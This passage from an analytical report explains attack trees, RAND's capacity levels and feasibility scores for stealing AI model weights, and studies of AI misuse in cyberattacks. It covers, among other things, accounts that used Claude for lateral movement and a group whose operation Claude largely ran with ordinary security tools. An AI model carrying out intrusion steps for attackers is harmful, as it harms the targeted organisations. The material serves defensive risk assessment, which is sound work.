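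Rankings are also more reliable when the gap between classes is large. In Verizon's data, no plausible amount of relabelling would put pretexting (6%) ahead of exploitation (31%). The order of phishing and credential abuse is much less certain, because adding the new class was enough to turn a tie at 16% into a three-point gap.

A technique that no one reports may still be in use. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 industry sources and found that 36% of the techniques in ATT&CK appeared in none of them. Attackers may rarely use those techniques, but it may also be that nobody can detect them or that analysts file them under a neighbouring technique, so a company shouldn't drop a defence just because the attack it stops has a count of zero.

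Disagreement does little harm to the investigation of a single incident if the record includes the evidence and allows more than one label. Searching old cases also works tolerably well if the analyst looks under neighbouring techniques. Disagreement does the most harm when one label or score automatically triggers a decision. An insurer that set premiums by ATT&CK coverage would partly be charging customers for their vendors' labelling habits. A company that patches everything scored 7.0 or above this week and leaves the rest until next month is relying on a five-minute judgement, and the same person might well have scored a 7.0 flaw 6.9 on another day. It should have a second person score anything close to the threshold while consulting the official guidance.

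## How is a taxonomy turned into an estimate of risk?

To estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, a company has to start with a list of methods and work out which ones an attacker must combine, which can replace one another, and how likely each is to work. Security analysts often do this with an attack tree, a kind of diagram that Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999.

At the top of the tree is the attacker's goal, such as copying a company's model weights. Below the goal are the routes that lead to it, and below each route are its steps. Two rules turn the diagram into a probability:

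- If every step in a route must succeed, multiply the steps' probabilities.
- If any one of several routes is enough, multiply the routes' chances of failure and subtract the result from 1.

Adding the routes' probabilities would double-count the cases in which both routes succeed. Two routes with a 60% chance each would add up to 120%. Under the second rule, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.4 × 0.4), or 84%.

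### A worked example

Suppose the company in the invented help-desk incident faces two routes to its weights. The probabilities are invented too.

| Route | Steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Help desk | Staff reset the password (0.3); the caller exploits the server to become an administrator (0.5); the caller finds the second copy of the weights and gets it out (0.6) | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09 |
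| Poisoned package | The company installs a package that contains the attacker's code (0.05); the code finds an exposed key that opens the storage (0.5) | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 |

An attacker who tries both routes succeeds with probability 1 − (0.91 × 0.975), or about 0.113. If ten such attackers each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.887¹⁰, or about 0.70.

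The tree also shows where a defence would help most. If the help desk starts calling employees back on a known number, the chance that it resets a password for an impostor might fall from 0.3 to 0.05. The chance of a successful attack through the help desk then drops to 0.015 and the total to about 0.04, so the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about a third. Halving the chance of installing a poisoned package would lower the original total only from 0.113 to 0.101.

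To draw the tree, the company has to decide whether each step is necessary. If the caller could have found the openly stored copy just as easily without administrator rights, the middle step doesn't belong in the route. The route's chance is then 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the total is about 0.20. The correction matters even more for the choice of defence, because patching the server blocks the help-desk route in the first tree but has no effect in the corrected one.

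An attack graph is a related diagram in which arrows, representing methods, connect the positions an attacker can reach, such as "logged in as an employee". Each position appears only once, which makes shared steps easier to see. Both routes in the example end at the same storage, so restricting who can read it would obstruct both. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) offers a format called Attack Flow, which helps defenders turn evidence from real incidents into a connected sequence of the attacker's actions.

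### What makes the answer wrong

The arithmetic is simple, but it relies on assumptions that are often false.

Multiplying the steps assumes that success at one doesn't change the chances at the next. Suppose half of all companies are careless and half are careful:

| | Reset | Exploit | Copy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless company | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Careful company | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.006 |
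| Average | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.183 |

Each step's average is the same as before, but the average chance of completing the route is 0.183, about twice the 0.09 from multiplying the averages. A company that resets passwords for strangers is probably also slow to patch its servers, so an attacker who succeeds at the first step has usually found an easy target.

Repeated attempts are not independent either. If each try at the help-desk route had an independent 0.09 chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 61% of the time. In the careless-and-careful example, the figure for ten tries against one randomly chosen company is only about 52%, because most of the extra tries at a careful company fail too. A failed call may also make the help desk more suspicious of later ones.

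Attackers can also switch routes. The estimate of 0.04 after the help desk improves assumes attackers put no more effort into poisoned packages than before. If they shift the effort they save to this route and raise the chance of planting a package from 0.05 to 0.15, the risk from poisoned packages rises to 0.075 and the total to about 0.089. The new help desk procedure then removes about a fifth of the original risk instead of almost two-thirds.

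The tree contains only the routes somebody thought of. Suppose the company overlooked a third route with a 0.10 chance of success, such as bribing an engineer. The true total would be about 0.20 before the improvement and 0.14 after it. The company would believe it had cut its risk by almost two-thirds when it had cut it by about a third.

Small errors in the inputs can compound. If each of the three help-desk probabilities could be 0.1 too high or too low, the route's chance of success could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.17. An attack tree is therefore usually better for comparing defences than for predicting how often attacks will succeed.

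### RAND's five operational capacities

The same step is easier for some attackers than for others, and a single probability for each step hides those differences. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* divides attacking operations into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and estimates how feasible each method is for each capacity.

| Capacity | Roughly comparable to | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
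| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
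| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

Operations at OC4 and OC5 also have state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. Operations at each level can do everything that those at lower levels can.

The scale rates operations rather than attackers. A state's routine operation may be OC4 while its most important one is OC5, and a capable criminal group that attacks thousands of companies indiscriminately may be working at OC2. A company therefore has to consider both who might attack it and how much effort they would put in. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a company doesn't have to be a government's top target to face one.

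Insiders fit awkwardly in OC3. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND groups insiders with syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the defences only partly overlap.

### What a feasibility score means

For each of its 38 attack vectors, RAND gives each capacity a score from 1 to 5. The score represents the chance that one operation succeeds against one target:

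| Score | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20% |
| 2 | 20–40% |
| 3 | 40–60% |
| 4 | 60–80% |
| 5 | More than 80% |

The experts were asked to imagine an average technology company with only widely available security measures. For methods that defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed the company had that defence. The score combines the chance that the vulnerability is present, the attacker's ability to exploit it, and the attacker's willingness to accept the cost and risk. If attackers within a capacity differ, the score describes the one best at that method.

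Here are some of the scores:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Vulnerabilities for which a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Extra, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong configuration | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Code built into the organisation's own software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
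| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Intentional backdoors in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

More money raises the scores for some attack methods much more than for others. The score for zero-days at scale rises from 1 to 5, while the score for wrong configuration never exceeds 3. This is probably because an attacker can buy exploits, but can only use a bad setting if the company has made one.

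RAND's scores are not probabilities of separate steps, so multiplying them along a route in an attack tree can count the same difficulty twice. Each score already reflects whether the attacker can carry out the other attacks that the method depends on. For an OC2 attacker, the three steps of the help-desk route correspond to social engineering (4), expanding illegitimate access (3) and extra copies (2). Multiplying the midpoints of their ranges gives 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.1. That figure looks plausible, but it counts the difficulty of getting into the network once in the score for social engineering and again, in part, in the score for extra copies.

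### From scores to security levels

RAND instead uses the scores mainly to decide which defences a company needs. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to protect a system against the matching operational capacity. A defence against a vector belongs in the lowest level whose matching capacity scores above 1 for that vector.

Individual zero-days, for example, score 1 at OC1 and 2 at OC2, so defences against them start at SL2. Applying the rule to all 38 vectors gives this pattern:

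| Level | Vectors that first score above 1 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 10 | Social engineering, unpatched vulnerabilities, extra copies |
| SL2 | 5 | Individual zero-days, supply chain attacks through code |
| SL3 | 14 | Bribes, zero-days at scale, alternative ways to log in |
| SL4 | 8 | Intentional backdoors in access control, model extraction, placing a candidate in a job |
| SL5 | 1 | Military takeover |

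RAND says eight vectors are infeasible up to OC3 but feasible at OC4 or OC5. Its scores show nine, because military takeover becomes feasible only at OC5.

SL5 also differs from SL4 by much more than one extra vector. An armed break-in scores 2 at OC4 and 4 at OC5, so a defence that is adequate at SL4 may be far too weak at SL5. Besides applying the rule, RAND considered how defences work together and where a company needs a second layer in case the first fails, and it revised the levels after consulting its experts.

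The weakest part of the rule is the cutoff, because a score of 1 can mean anything from no chance to a 20% chance of success. If a method works 15% of the time, ten independent attempts have an 80% chance of at least one success. RAND warns that many attempts raise the overall likelihood of success, but the rule still treats a score of 1 as infeasible. This could matter most at OC1, because amateurs are presumably the most numerous attackers. A company that attracts many of them may need some SL2 defences even if no capable criminal group is interested in it.

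### Where the experts disagreed

RAND first asked its experts for estimates, then showed them draft scores and asked for corrections, and finally held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion rather than calculated averages. RAND also disregarded expert claims that known cases contradicted, such as the claim that criminals couldn't use a method they had already used several times.

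This procedure uses each expert's time well, but it may make the experts seem to agree more than they did. People who see a draft score of 3 may let it stand even if they would have chosen 2 or 4 themselves. RAND describes the disagreements in general terms but does not give a range for each score.

The experts mostly agreed about software flaws, stolen credentials, defeated login checks and bypassed security. Their opinions varied widely on physical break-ins, supply chain attacks, human intelligence, and unusual ways into data or networks, and were especially mixed on zero-days at scale and side-channel attacks. They also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 attackers than about states, so the scores are least certain for states, which could do the most damage.

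Most experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were. They also agreed that insiders were a significant danger.

RAND gives several reasons to think its scores may be too low. States may use methods missing from its list. Cost estimates can also mislead, because an exploit for a web browser might cost $500,000 to develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it for much less. RAND also mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly. A company would find the weights harder to protect if its own government were willing to use state power against it.

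The scores also describe what was feasible in 2024. RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and the five AI-specific ones. It did not mark zero-days, although AI models have since become much better at finding and exploiting them. If an amateur with a capable model now has more than a 20% chance of using a zero-day successfully, RAND's rule would move the defences from SL2 to SL1.

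### Extending the method to know-how

RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights applies the same five capacities to the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. These insights are valuable because they save computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, largely because of better algorithms.

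A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but an insight may be in code, documents, messages and many people's heads. Participants in RAND's study rated human intelligence and weaknesses in staff procedures as highly feasible ways to steal insights at every capacity from OC1 to OC5. In the report on weights, bribery scored only 1 at OC1 and OC2. An amateur who can't bribe an engineer to copy a huge file could still pick up an insight by listening at a conference.

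Because of this, the rule for assigning defences is less informative about how to protect insights. If a method is feasible for everyone, the rule puts defences against it in the lowest level and gives no guidance on what the higher levels should add. RAND's higher levels mainly add stricter compartmentalisation, limiting how much information any one person, team or computer holds.

The lowest two of the five insight security levels consist largely of ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information, an insider-threat programme, separated networks and supplier checks. The top two may require shielded buildings, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A company might need a government's help to introduce some of these measures.

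A company can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. RAND gives the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. That choice depends on the value of each asset as well as the feasibility of an attack, but RAND's scores measure only feasibility.

### Attack chains in AI risk assessment

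AI developers similarly want to know how much a new model would help an attacker. Testing the model on hacking puzzles gives only a partial answer, because solving problems like these may not be the difficult part of a real attack.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Google DeepMind, 2025) starts from complete attacks. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 real instances of AI involvement in cyber incidents and identified seven typical attack chains. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages where help from AI would make the most difference, and selected tests of the skills those stages require.

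One bottleneck can matter more than all the other steps in an attack. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of expert work on an exploit and four hours of writing convincing messages. A model that writes the messages instantly cuts the total time by less than 4%, while one that halves the work on the exploit cuts it by nearly half. The second model is more worrying, even if the first does better on a general test.

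The method depends on past attacks, so it can miss a route that took too many resources for anyone to use before AI. Bottlenecks also move, so evaluators have to repeat the analysis. For example, once a model can write exploits in hours, the slowest stage may become finding valuable data or getting it out unnoticed.

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published a more quantitative approach in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The paper contains nine models of different kinds of attack, with steps taken from ATT&CK. Each model estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm from a successful attack.

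An invented example shows why all four matter. If 200 attackers each make five attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI lets each attacker make ten attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected loss triples to $60 million. Most of the increase comes from the extra attempts, which an evaluation that measured only the success rate would miss.

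SaferAI's researchers asked experts how a model's scores on two benchmarks of hacking skill would affect the estimates. They used a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see each other's answers and can then revise their own. They also used AI models to simulate experts. A computer then repeated the calculation many times with values drawn from the estimated ranges to produce a spread of possible outcomes.

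Showing the spread is better than giving a single number. But the link between a benchmark score and success in a real attack is still the most doubtful part, because there is little data to check it against. Simulated experts don't solve that problem. If they all run on similar models, they may make the same mistake, and their agreement would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

### Does using more techniques make an attacker more dangerous?

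Counting an attacker's ATT&CK techniques gives a quick but rough estimate of danger. An attacker who can do many things probably has more skill or money, but the count does not show how the techniques fit together. Suppose an attacker uses five techniques that each work half of the time, independently of one another. The attacker's chance of success is about 97% if any one technique is enough, but about 3% if all five must work.

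Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, provide some data. They studied the 832 accounts mentioned earlier, which Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They identified the ATT&CK techniques that each account had used Claude for, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100:

| Part of the score | Points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the user's intent was, the user's skill, links to known threats, and attempts to avoid detection |
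| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could help with the harm, and the risk of the interface used |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential harm |

"Vulnerability" has an unusual meaning here, since it describes the help available from the model and not a flaw in the victim's system.

Guru and colleagues add the scores for threat, vulnerability and impact, while traditional risk formulas multiply them. Suppose a user with clear criminal intent gets Claude to build a working malicious program, but Anthropic finds no victim. The account might score 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact. Multiplying these scores would give zero, even though Anthropic has good reason to investigate, while adding them gives 60. Adding the scores is sensible for deciding which accounts need attention, but the total is not a probability, and an account with 80 points isn't necessarily twice as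 dangerous as one with 40.

The number of techniques was a poor guide to the score. Its linear correlation with the score was 0.27, so it accounts for only about 7% (0.27 squared) of the variation in the scores.

The highest-scoring actor was a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It scored 100 and used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16. But dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more.

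The attackers' actions were more informative. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, or moving from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, while the median number of techniques stayed at 16. Better detection may explain part of that rise.

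These results have three important limits.

Guru and colleagues' sample included only accounts with enough recorded detail to map onto ATT&CK. Accounts with sparse records probably tended to show few techniques, so leaving them out narrows the range of counts, which usually weakens a correlation. The study also covers only people whom Anthropic caught, and those it banned quickly had less time to show what they could do.

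Another limit is that Anthropic designed the score itself. Guru and colleagues write that activities such as lateral movement carry the highest risk weight in their scoring, so it is not surprising that accounts engaged in them scored highly. The researchers checked for one possible distortion by removing technical skill from the score, and the ranking of accounts barely changed. But that shows only that the score does not depend heavily on technical skill.

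Most importantly, the study did not compare technique counts with the damage attackers caused. The low correlation of 0.27 between technique counts and Anthropic's score shows that the two measure different things. It is still reasonable to doubt technique counts, especially since the arithmetic gives an independent reason to. But the correlation would be much stronger evidence against them if researchers had first shown that the score predicts harm.

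### Does ATT&CK version 20 cover autonomous attacks?

Guru and colleagues think GTG-1002 was dangerous because of how it combined its techniques. It connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools and let the model carry out much of the operation, including choosing what to examine next. People set the overall direction and controlled the final removal of the data. Each action fitted an existing ATT&CK technique, but ATT&CK had no entry for an AI system that links the actions and makes decisions along the way. Guru and colleagues therefore asked for new categories that cut across the existing ones.

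They had used version 18. Version 20 came out four months after their study and only partly addresses the complaint. Besides the AI-related additions described earlier, Rees lists a new technique called Anti-Automation Evasion under Stealth. But MITRE's summary of the release doesn't mention a cross-cutting category for autonomous operation.

Adding another technique probably wouldn't solve the problem, because a technique describes how an attacker achieves a goal, while autonomy concerns who decides what to do next. If a person and an AI agent each logged in with the same stolen password, Valid Accounts would be the correct technique in both cases. A separate field in the incident record would be more useful, and could list which decisions the AI made and which a person approved.

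Such a field would need more than a yes or no. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* describes AI-enabled attacks as "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated". But in the intrusion it covers, an attacker with no demonstrated expertise in industrial equipment found a possible route to it within hours of entering the office network. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who use AI agent frameworks built for security testing. AI can therefore make an attack much faster even when a person still makes some of the decisions.

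An attack tree can represent this effect without a new ATT&CK category by including the extra attempts that a faster agent can make. In the worked example, ten independent attempts had a 70% chance of success. Thirty would have about a 97% chance, even if the agent used no new techniques and was no better at any single step.
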